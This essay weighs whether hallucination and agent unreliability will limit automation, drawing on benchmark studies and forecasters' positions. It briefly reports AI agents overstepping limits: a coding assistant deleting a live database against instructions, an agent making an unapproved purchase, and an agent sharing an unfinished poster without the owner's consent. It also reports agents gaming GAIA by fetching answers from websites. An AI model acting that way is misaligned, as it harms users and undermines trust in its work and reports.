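# Do AI weaknesses that resist fixing forecast lasting limits on automation?

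## What it means for a weakness to survive targeting

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using a web browser, a file system or other software. Businesses hope to automate much of their office work with them, and AI developers hope to automate AI research itself. Two weaknesses have hindered both goals since the first chatbots reached the public. Models state falsehoods as fact, and agents that do well on short tasks often go wrong somewhere in long ones. Both problems remain after years of work by developers, and forecasters disagree about what that implies. A problem that persists despite so much effort may be fundamental, but AI researchers have also solved problems that had looked permanent for decades.

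### Hallucination and unreliability

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a strong open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns the statistical patterns of a large body text. Strangers' birthdays follow no pattern that it could learn. They show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should give false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays. Developers then refine the model in post-training, often to reduce hallucinations. But most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores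 a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who tune their models for test scores teach them to guess when they don't know the answer.

Reliability is the broader notion of how dependably a system behaves. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a four-part definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable agent gets the same result on repeated runs, copes with small changes in wording or tools, signals when it is likely to fail, and does limited harm when it does fail. Average accuracy measures none of these properties. If one agent fails on the same tenth of its tasks every time and another fails on a random tenth, their accuracy is identical, but a manager can plan around only the first agent's failures.

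### What counts as targeting

Targeting means sustained effort by developers to remove a known weakness, through training, data, benchmarks (standard tests), research or product work. Users may complain for years about a fault that no developer has seriously tried to fix, in which case its survival is almost no evidence of how hard it would be to fix. Outsiders can judge whether developers have really tried by looking at their stated priorities, their tests for the fault, the losses it causes them and the money they spend.

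Hallucination meets most of these criteria. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, describe "extensive work on the problem" and cite several training methods that have reduced it. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists three dedicated tests, and the testing company Artificial Analysis added another with *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a set of 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics. Its main score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above one half.

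However, Kalai and colleagues also note that hallucination tests have had trouble gaining wide use, and that the tests developers care about most still reward guessing. Developers were therefore encouraging hallucination while trying to reduce it. If that is a large part of why hallucination has lasted, its persistence is weaker evidence of a deep obstacle than the years of effort suggest.

Companies have had plenty of reason to make AI agents more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues note that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's approval. They also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, whose most common concern about AI was unreliability, including hallucinations and the burden of checking for them.

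Spending is harder to trace because developers seldom publish what they spend on a single fault. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* links recent progress on longer tasks to a growing share of computing used for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. That training improves general skill, so only part of it can count as targeting unreliability. Some components of reliability may have received little attention. Rabanser and colleagues find noticeable gains in calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual success), which they take as a sign of deliberate training, but little gain in getting the same result twice.

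### Four meanings of "persistent"

A persistent weakness is one that still matters in use after years of targeting, even if it has become rarer. "Persistent" can refer to any of four situations, each of which supports a different forecast.

Rabanser and colleagues find no clear improvement in agents' ability to tell their own successes from their failures on GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as web research.

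A weakness can also survive targeting by shrinking more slowly than average accuracy improves. The same researchers report that over two years, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. The weakness is shrinking, but it stands out more each year because accuracy is improving faster.

Performance can also improve quickly and still fall short of what a use requires. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The rate rose sixfold, but a client relying on the agent alone would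 still reject about five projects in six.

Finally, harder tasks can hide improvement. When Artificial Analysis revised its hallucination test in October 2026, it dropped the questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although no model had got worse. Incident counts mislead in a similar way. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached a hundred suspected or confirmed UK cases in October. The tally shows that hallucination still causes trouble in use, but not whether models hallucinate more or less often than before, because the number of lawyers who use AI has also changed.

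A single test can support several of these readings. Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions it does not get right. In November 2025 the lowest rate of any model was 26%, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. A year later, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The two question sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but the drop is large. The model with the most right answers, Claude Fable 5.1, got 68% right with a net score (right minus wrong) of 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong and had a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Developers can evidently build models that hallucinate much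 less, but the model that gets the most questions right still hallucinates often. Whether it is better than Gemini 4 Carbon depends on how much harm a false answer does.

### How small errors compound

An error rate that looks negligible on a single step can make a long task likely to fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*.

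| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right will fail most 100-step tasks. Cutting its errors tenfold raises its success on those tasks from 37% to 90%, or lets it take on tasks ten times as long with the same odds as before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that once step accuracy is high, gains that look trivial on a short test greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. The same formula can also support pessimism, because a strict standard for success shortens those tasks just as sharply. At 99.9% accuracy per step, an agent completes a 693-step task half the time, but if the employer wants success 99 times in 100, the task can be only 10 steps long.

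Real agents depart from the formula. In the paper's own experiments, step accuracy changes over the course of a task, and models sometimes correct their mistakes. Errors may also cluster. If all of an agent's errors fall in a few impossible tasks, it completes the rest without error, however long they are. Checking can also raise accuracy. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the agent retries each failed step once, 99% accuracy per step becomes about 99.9%. The table therefore shows how strongly results depend on small error rates, but it is a poor guide to how any particular agent will perform.

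### Tasks, jobs and fields of research

A bottleneck is the part of a process that limits the whole, however much the other parts improve. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. Some bottlenecks are AI weaknesses, but others, such as recruiting patients for a clinical trial and waiting for the results, have nothing to do with AI's abilities.

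*The Shape of AI*, a late-2025 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes how researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which pool the medical studies on a question. The project took two days, against an estimated twelve work-years by the usual method, and the system was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email study authors for unpublished data. These gaps caused under 1% of the errors, yet because of them a human expert still had to finish the work. A forecaster could cite the case as evidence that bottlenecks prevent full automation, or that AI can eliminate nearly all the human labor even while a bottleneck remains.

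Which reading matters depends on whether one expects AI to automate tasks or whole jobs. To automate a task, such as extracting figures from a paper, a system has to deliver one usable result. A job combines many tasks with deciding what to do next and taking responsibility for the outcome. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models scored 65% on average. This doesn't mean they can do 65% of an employee's work, because a colleague may need hours to repair a report that misses a third of its requirements.

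To automate a field of research, AI would also have to choose the questions, run the experiments and judge the results without people. A field can speed up greatly well before that point. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an outside investigation of Anthropic, which found that the company's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably most of the reason the faster pace has held. Anthropic's researchers were still working throughout this period.

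### What a usable forecast must name

A forecast that others can check specifies the weakness, the level of performance required, the date and the work to be automated. For example, a forecast could be that by the end of 2028, a law firm will be able to file AI-drafted court documents without reading them, with fewer than one false citation in 10,000. "Hallucination will be solved" is too vague to use as a forecast because nobody could say when it had come true.

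The level is the item that forecasters most easily leave vague, and it can greatly change a forecast. AISI extrapolates a trend in software tasks to project that systems will complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability by 2030. If such a system makes errors at a constant rate as it works, then by the arithmetic above, the tasks it completes 99% of the time are about seventy times shorter, or a little over two working hours.

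The choice of work matters about as much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of how long a task AI can complete with figures OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

### AI in December 2026 and the three positions

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and that its remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on a test of operating ordinary software, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Progress is fastest on verifiable tasks, such as code and mathematics, whose results people or machines can check quickly and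 clearly. It is slower on judgment tasks, which have no such check. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

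Forecasters who look at this record take three main positions. Some expect the weaknesses to last for years and to keep people necessary in most jobs and in AI research, because better models have so far brought only modest gains in reliability. Others expect a sudden end, in which developers concentrate on the one problem that holds back a whole kind of work, and fixing it makes the rest of that work possible to automate. One Useful Thing argues that this has already happened with image generation. Still others see the weaknesses already declining steadily, and point to measurements such as METR's time horizons, which track the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizons in November.

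## The case that persistent weaknesses will hold automation back for years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who co-wrote the Princeton study of agent reliability by Rabanser and colleagues, expect AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led the self-driving AI team at Tesla, said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to make agents work well enough to stand in for employees. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since before ChatGPT that models which learn statistical patterns have no stable picture of the world and will keep making things up until developers adopt a different design. Narayanan, Kapoor and Karpathy see a long list of engineering problems rather than a flaw in the technology itself.

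Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, have since conceded part of the argument. In May they examined Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They objected that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they also counted the report as further evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They base their forecast of slow effects on jobs on the time companies need to build products, reorganize work and deal with regulation, so it could come true even if hallucination and unreliability disappeared tomorrow.

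Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, makes the narrower claim that unreliability will last, but concedes that nobody can be very confident of this. Between them, these writers rely on four arguments: years of effort have brought little progress, making models reliable takes different engineering from making them capable, learning from the real world is slow, and models do not keep what they learn on the job.

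### Years of effort with modest returns

If a rich industry has tried for years to remove a fault and failed, the fault is probably hard to remove. As a rough measure of the effort, Arachne estimates that effective compute, which counts both the amount of computing and how efficiently developers use it, has grown about tenfold a year since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, or roughly 10,000-fold over four years. On standard tests, each equal gain in accuracy tends to take several times as much compute as the last. Arachne also gives reasons to doubt that compute can keep growing at this pace. The largest builders of data centers were about to spend more than their businesses bring in, and US electricity supply is tight.

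Only part of that compute counts as targeting, however, and the Princeton study offers some evidence on where the effort went.

### The price of each further nine

Engineers count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Karpathy said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that each nine takes about as much work as the one before. His team at Tesla achieved two or three nines in about five years of working on self-driving cars. If each nine takes two years, a product that succeeds in 90% of demonstrations today will need six more years to reach 99.99%.

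Under this rule, AI agents can keep improving. When errors compound, each extra nine of reliability lets an agent take on tasks about ten times as long with the same odds of success. If every nine took the same amount of effort, task lengths would grow exponentially with effort, which is roughly what the optimists say is happening. They could accept Karpathy's rule and still disagree with him about how long a nine takes and how many a given job needs.

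Rabanser and colleagues suggest one reason why nines of reliability may come slowly. Traditional reliability engineering starts from a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands on the system and fixed limits on the conditions in which it runs. These let US aviation authorities set a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Agents have none of the three, because they can reach the right result by an unsafe route, they can encounter any web page or instruction, and the software around them keeps changing. Without a list of the demands an agent will face, nobody can calculate a meaningful failure rate for it.

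Making models bigger may not help either. Smaller models in the study were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways.

Companies can get around some of this by narrowing the job. An agent that handles only refunds, with hand-written rules for the odd cases, meets far fewer unexpected situations than a general assistant. But then each task needs its own product, and automation spreads only as fast as companies can build them.

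### Lessons that arrive slowly

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and Narayanan debate whether the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. Narayanan claims that agents will have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organizations. Developers must wait for failures to happen, and customers may not want to be exposed to them. Some errors also do more harm than others. A research tool that writes a bad report wastes an hour of reading, while a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing has spent the customer's money. Narayanan thinks this difference explains much of why people find some agents useful and not others.

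Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada case that shows how long it can take to learn from a single AI error. The airline's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. He bought a full-price ticket, flew to the funeral, asked for the refund and was turned down. The error became undeniable only when he took the airline to a tribunal and won.

Basic statistics strengthens Narayanan's argument. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in *N* attempts, a tester needs about 3*N* attempts in a row without a failure. Showing a failure rate below one in 100 takes about 300 clean runs, and below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. So even if each additional nine of reliability takes the same effort to build, confirming it takes ten times as many runs as the last. A customer-service agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day could supply 30,000 runs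 in a month. An agent that manages company acquisitions for a bank with fifty deals a year would need 600 years. If a thousand banks pooled their records, the wait would fall to about seven months, but competitors have little wish to share them.

Good simulations would remove most of this delay, and Narayanan told Cotra that convincing ones, or strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, would count against his thesis. He also said he would be persuaded if a small team built an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell, because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would produce such an agent.

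Google's operating system is some way from meeting that test. A few dozen agents working at length built something a single model would have struggled to make, but agents can run and check software as they write it, and a mistake only means trying again. Public examples of simple operating systems are also easy to find. The experiment is therefore better evidence about verifiable tasks than about weddings.

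### Workers who forget

A new employee who files an expense claim wrongly usually gets it right the next time. A language model usually does not learn this way, because its developers stop adjusting its internal settings when training ends. A correction lasts only for the conversation unless someone keeps it in a file that the model reads before each task. Dwarkesh Patel once gave this limit on learning as a main reason to expect slow automation. The limit also makes real-world feedback less useful, because failures at one company improve the model only if they reach the developer and affect the next round of training.

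Notes can replace memory only if an agent uses them well. Arachne cites LOCA-Bench, which gives agents the same kind of office task in larger and larger working environments. The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 96% of tasks with about 8,000 tokens of material (a token is a word or part of a word) and on 14.7% with 256,000. If an agent wrote down everything it learned in a year on the job, its notes would soon exceed 256,000 tokens. Opus 4.5 is now several generations old, and newer models may do much better, but the result shows why a longer file of notes is not enough to give an agent experience.

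Agents are also poor at asking for information they need. Human-in-Loop-Bench tests this with programming and database tasks that are missing a piece of information, which the agent can get by asking a simulated user. With full information, models solved about 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to notice the gap and ask, they solved between 4% and 24%. By mid-2026 the best score had reached only about 29%. New employees learn much of their job by asking colleagues, so this weakness may matter more in offices than on tests that supply all the information at the start.

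This argument is probably the most vulnerable to a sudden change. It gives no reason to think that lasting learning is impossible, and a developer who found a safe way to keep updating a model while it is in use would also speed up learning from real failures.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton provide the most detailed measurements behind the pessimistic case, in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates airline customer service, in which the agent talks to a customer, searches a database and makes changes such as refunds and cancellations. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline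 tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the models' adjustable randomness to zero where it could, so most of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load. It then reworded the instructions in five ways, made a fifth of tool calls fail, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. Another model searched the records for rule violations, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity.

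These measurements cover four parts of reliability: consistency, robustness to small changes, predictability and safety. The researchers average the first three into an overall score but keep safety separate, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look good on average.

The main measure of consistency is outcome consistency, which equals (2*p* − 1)² for a task on which an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts. An agent that succeeds in all five of its attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose one agent always passes six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, while another passes every task on three attempts out of five. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first agent's consistency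 is 1 and the second's is 0.04.

An early draft, announced in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, covered 14 models and used a faulty version of this formula that gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team fixed the formula for the final version, added newer models and closed several loopholes on GAIA, where some agents had gone straight to websites that hosted the answers. Reliability still improved far less than accuracy overall. It improved moderately on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

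### What improved

The overall score doesn't show how widely its parts differ. The table groups the tracker's 15 agents by accuracy and averages their scores within each group. A score of 1 is perfect in every column except accuracy. In the column for telling successes from failures, an agent would score 0.5 by guessing.

| Agents | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Telling successes from failures | Rule-following |
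|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five least accurate | 33% | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Middle five | 56% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Five most accurate | 77% | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

The accurate agents are much better calibrated and much better at following rules. The share of tasks with a broken rule falls from 15% to 3%, although Arachne notes that Claude Opus 4.7 still committed medium or serious violations on 12% of tasks by the study's count. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violations.

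Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures barely changes. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by taking one task that the agent got right and one that it got wrong, and asking how often the agent was more confident about the one it got right. The most accurate agent, at 80%, did this 54% of the time. An employer could more or less trust its estimate of how often it would succeed, but could not use its confidence to decide which work to check. For most agents on τ-bench, passing their least confident cases to a person would be no better than passing on random ones.

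Consistency scores are harder to interpret because the formula favors agents whose accuracy is near 0% or 100%. The least accurate agent, which succeeds on only 17% of attempts, scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87, and none of the others scores above 0.80. Some of this apparent progress is a by-product of accuracy, because consistency has to rise as accuracy approaches 100%.

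From run to run, agents were also more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. They handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the researchers reworded the request, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead the agent to search for something different.

### How far the results generalize

The study's two tests are a small sample of the work people do, and each of the 26 tasks on τ-bench counts for almost four percentage points. The newest models in the study are well behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the study cannot establish how reliable agents are in December 2026.

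The choice of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, is a more serious problem. The team used one scaffold per test, and a better one might have produced steadier agents. In Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard from the same group, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, when the team ran it with Anthropic's Claude Code instead of their own scaffold, so part of the apparent weakness came from the scaffold rather than the model. After also correcting some grading errors, the team declared the test solved. Other choices in the study made the agents look steadier than they would often be in practice. People often get the best accuracy by allowing more randomness than the study did, which would make results vary more.

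Arachne responds to the complaint about two tests by listing ten others from 2026. Most of them show only that models fail at hard tasks, which is as much a matter of capability as of reliability, but three report how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts. On TaxBench, which uses real tax questions, GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded on about 78% of single attempts and got about 29% of tasks right on all five attempts. If every task had the same 78% chance of success on every attempt, the second figure would be 0.78⁵, or about 29%. The failures therefore seem to be spread almost evenly across tasks, so a tax firm would have no category of question it could safely hand over.

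GPT-5.5 showed a quite different pattern on a τ-bench test with a banking setting, succeeding on about 37% of single attempts and on 21% of tasks four times out of four. If its failures had been spread evenly across tasks, the second figure would have been about 2%. This pattern is more useful despite the weaker score, since the bank could find the fifth of tasks that the agent does dependably and automate those.

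Businesses seem to have noticed that agents can do more than they do dependably. Arachne cites a study from February 2026 in which 68% of agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. That figure also reflects caution, habit and the cost of checking AI output, so it would probably lag behind any improvement in the models.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

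As long as models fall well short of perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how safely a company can use them. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that developers can ignore reliability and just keep raising accuracy, since a model that never fails is consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming to be certain. They agree that this is true of a perfect model but call the point "practically vacuous", because models are far from perfect on realistic tests and researchers keep writing harder ones.

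The reply works less well for jobs than for tests. Researchers replace a test when models master it, but an airline's refund desk handles much the same requests every year. If a model's accuracy on those requests rises from 80% to 99.9%, it will also become consistent on them, however models perform on the hardest new benchmark. The reply is stronger for jobs that change as AI improves. Narayanan expects many jobs to shift toward whatever AI still does badly as it takes over other tasks. Workers would then always be doing tasks on which models are unreliable, though there might be fewer and fewer such workers.

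High accuracy may also come slowly without separate work on reliability, because failures that change from run to run are harder for engineers to find and fix than failures that recur every time.

### Whether developers were trying

Inconsistency points to a deep problem only if developers have worked hard on it. Rabanser and colleagues see signs of deliberate training in the gains in calibration and safety, but they say consistency and the ability to spot failures are "either harder to optimize or not yet the focus". They cannot check which, because AI companies keep their training methods secret. On their tracker, they make a stronger claim, presenting the gains as evidence that deliberate work is effective.

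On that bolder reading, the study supports optimism. Developers fixed the faults they targeted, and they would fix the rest once they targeted those too. The remaining faults would not strictly count as persistent weaknesses, since developers would not yet have tried to fix them.

But the gain in calibration is weaker evidence of targeting than it looks. An agent that always claimed 82% confidence and had the average accuracy of each of the table's three groups would have calibration scores of about 0.51, 0.74 and 0.95. The real scores are 0.54, 0.72 and 0.86. This agent would have improved at least as much without learning anything about its own limits, just because its accuracy rose toward 82%. Some of the real gain may still be deliberate. The researchers single out recent Claude models, whose confidence follows their success rates much more closely than earlier models' confidence did.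 Rule-following is a better candidate for successful targeting, because companies clearly want to prevent unauthorized purchases and deleted databases, and have spent years training models to follow instructions.

Developers may also have reasons not to make their models more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time, and that a model in training has to explore to discover better strategies. If improving consistency reduces capability, companies that compete on capability will put it off. Inconsistency could then last for years without being technically hard to fix, and end soon after customers begin to choose products by their consistency. Tests that require success on every attempt have spread since τ-bench introduced the practice in 2024, so developers now have a score to aim for. If consistency stays flat for several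 years after developers start reporting that score themselves, the pessimists will have much better evidence than they have now.

### Hallucination and the reward for guessing

The same doubt about how much effort has gone into a fix applies to hallucination, because most tests still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues think models can avoid hallucinating, since a model can always decline to answer.

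They propose changing the scoring of the main tests that developers already care about. They would add an instruction to each question to answer only if more than, say, 90% confident, and would set the penalty for wrong answers to match. For a confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so a guess with probability *p* of being right gains points on average only if *p* is above *t*. At 90%, the penalty is nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, on average, so the model should answer "I don't know" instead. AA-Omniscience, the test from Artificial Analysis, in effect uses a threshold of 50%.

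If incentives are a large part of the problem, hallucination should fall quickly in models whose developers care about hallucination scores and stay high in others. The record since late 2025 fits this fairly well. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate fell from 26% in November 2025 to 4% on the revised test a year later. When GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, at 17%. Two Gemini 4 models now have the lowest rates, and Artificial Analysis ranks Command A+ third at 14%.

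A model can easily achieve a low rate by answering few questions. Just before Gemini 4, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B held the record, with a rate of 1% as measured by Artificial Analysis. It almost never gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, but a model that small knows few answers. Gemini 4 Carbon is more impressive because it also has the highest net score.

Anthropic's most capable models, by contrast, have become more likely to answer when uncertain. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 in September. The newer model answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4%, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Those figures imply that wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Right and wrong answers thus both rose by about 1.8 points, and the net score did not change. A test that counts only right answers would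 show an improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 also answers more often when it is uncertain.

This record weakens the claim that hallucination comes from a flaw no developer can fix. Within a year the best rate fell by more than four fifths, without the different kind of system that Marcus calls for. But the record does not show that developers can combine extensive knowledge with a low hallucination rate. A model with Fable 5.1's knowledge and Gemini 4 Carbon's tendency to decline rather than answer wrongly would get 68% of the revised test right and only about 4% wrong, instead of Fable's 22%, but no developer has released one. To build it, developers would have to train a model to withhold its wrong answers without losing its right ones, and models' ability to tell the two apart has barely improved on the Princeton tests.

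Professional tests are starting to change how they score work. Artificial Analysis now runs a version of a legal test from the company Harvey that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Developers who want to do well on this test can no longer treat made-up case citations as harmless.

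## The case that persistent weaknesses end suddenly

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes AI's weaknesses much as the pessimists do. In a December 2025 essay, he grants that hallucinations keep AI out of work that demands perfect accuracy, and that models' inability to learn permanently may be harder to fix than researchers expect. But he thinks forecasters misread such weaknesses, because when one weakness blocks a whole kind of work, that work looks far beyond AI until developers fix the weakness, and then much of it becomes possible at once.

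### One part that holds back the rest

Mollick borrows this idea from Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology who called the lagging part a "reverse salient", after the stretch of a battle line that falls behind the rest. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, gives the example of the ship's compass. From the mid-nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wood with iron and later added electric motors, and the magnetism of both threw off the compass. As guns gained range, errors in heading mattered more. Elmer Sperry and other inventors concentrated on the problem, funded by an arms race. By the eve of the First World War, several had introduced gyrocompasses, which rely on the earth's rotation instead of its magnetism.

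Electric power developed in a similar way. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), the hardest problems attracted many inventors, who often solved them independently at about the same time. If enough people work separately on the same problem, solving it doesn't depend on any one of them. AI companies also compete to fix much the same faults. Mollick says that models improved rapidly at mathematics once it became an obvious barrier.

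### Slide decks

Mollick's main example is the slide presentation. By late 2025, chatbots had been able for over a year to pick out a document's main points and plan slides around them. But they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. They could instead draw each slide as a picture, but AutoPresent, a 2025 project cited in *Design First, Code Later* (2026), found that code gave better slides and more control over them.

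In November 2025, Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro in Slides, Vids, Gemini app, and NotebookLM* announced an image model that could put coherent, correctly spelled text in a picture. NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a user's own documents, could then draw each slide as a single image. Mollick used it to make decks that looked hand-drawn or inspired by 1980s punk.

*PresentBench* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports his impression. It tested slide generators on 238 assignments, each with source documents and a checklist of about 54 yes-or-no items, and NotebookLM did clearly better than the others. But it compared whole products, so the result doesn't separate the image model's contribution from that of the language model that planned the slides.

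Another serious drawback of the new decks was that nobody could edit the pictures. Google introduced revisions in March (*New ways to customize and interact with your content in NotebookLM*, 2026). According to Google's *Generate a Slide Deck in NotebookLM*, users describe the changes they want and the tool generates a new deck without consulting the source documents again. In June, Google (2026) announced that its Gemini model could build a full deck of ordinary, editable slides from one prompt. Decks that office workers could correct by hand therefore arrived seven months after the breakthrough in images.

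Meanwhile, models had become much better at writing code. In *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), researchers at Peking University and Alibaba decided against generating slides as images because the images often contained severe text errors, gave less control and cost more to make. Others continue to work on images, and *InfoVis* (2026) includes a test with 1,527 cases of generating and editing them. Slides therefore improved by two routes, both of which relied heavily on general advances in image generation and coding.

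### New gaps after each advance

Mollick doesn't conclude that AI will replace consultants once it makes good slides, because consultants also have to win people's support and work out what a client needs but hasn't said. So far, he writes, every sudden advance in AI has left new gaps that people have to fill. Hughes found the same pattern in older technologies, where improving one part often caused problems in another, as when iron hulls made ships' compasses inaccurate.

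Mollick's later writing gives some examples. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) says that AI went from terrible to superhuman at mathematics while remaining quite a bad writer of long texts. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) discusses a weakness that became important only when agents were good enough to join a team. In a study he describes, Google researchers placed an agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. It did a lot of useful work, but it also bothered senior people with minor problems and shared a link to an unfinished poster that the owner had not wanted anyone to see.

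A forecaster could therefore accept that individual weaknesses end suddenly and still expect jobs to change slowly. The speed of automation would depend on how many weaknesses remain after each fix and how long each takes to resolve.

### Crossing a threshold of usefulness

A weakness can shrink steadily while its practical effects change abruptly. Suppose an employee can either do a task in an hour or spend 40 minutes checking an AI's attempt, then do the task from scratch if the attempt is wrong. If the AI's success rate is *p*, using it takes an average of 40 + 60(1 − *p*) minutes. That is 64 minutes at a 60% success rate, which is slower than working without the AI, and 58 minutes at 70%, which is faster. Improvement from 0% to 60% would therefore save this employee no time, but a further rise to 70% would make the AI worth using.

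Small gains in accuracy matter even more in long tasks, because errors compound. Insight Partners' *The jagged frontier of generative AI* (2026), a summary of a talk with Mollick, reports that a slight improvement can let agents take on two or three times as much work.

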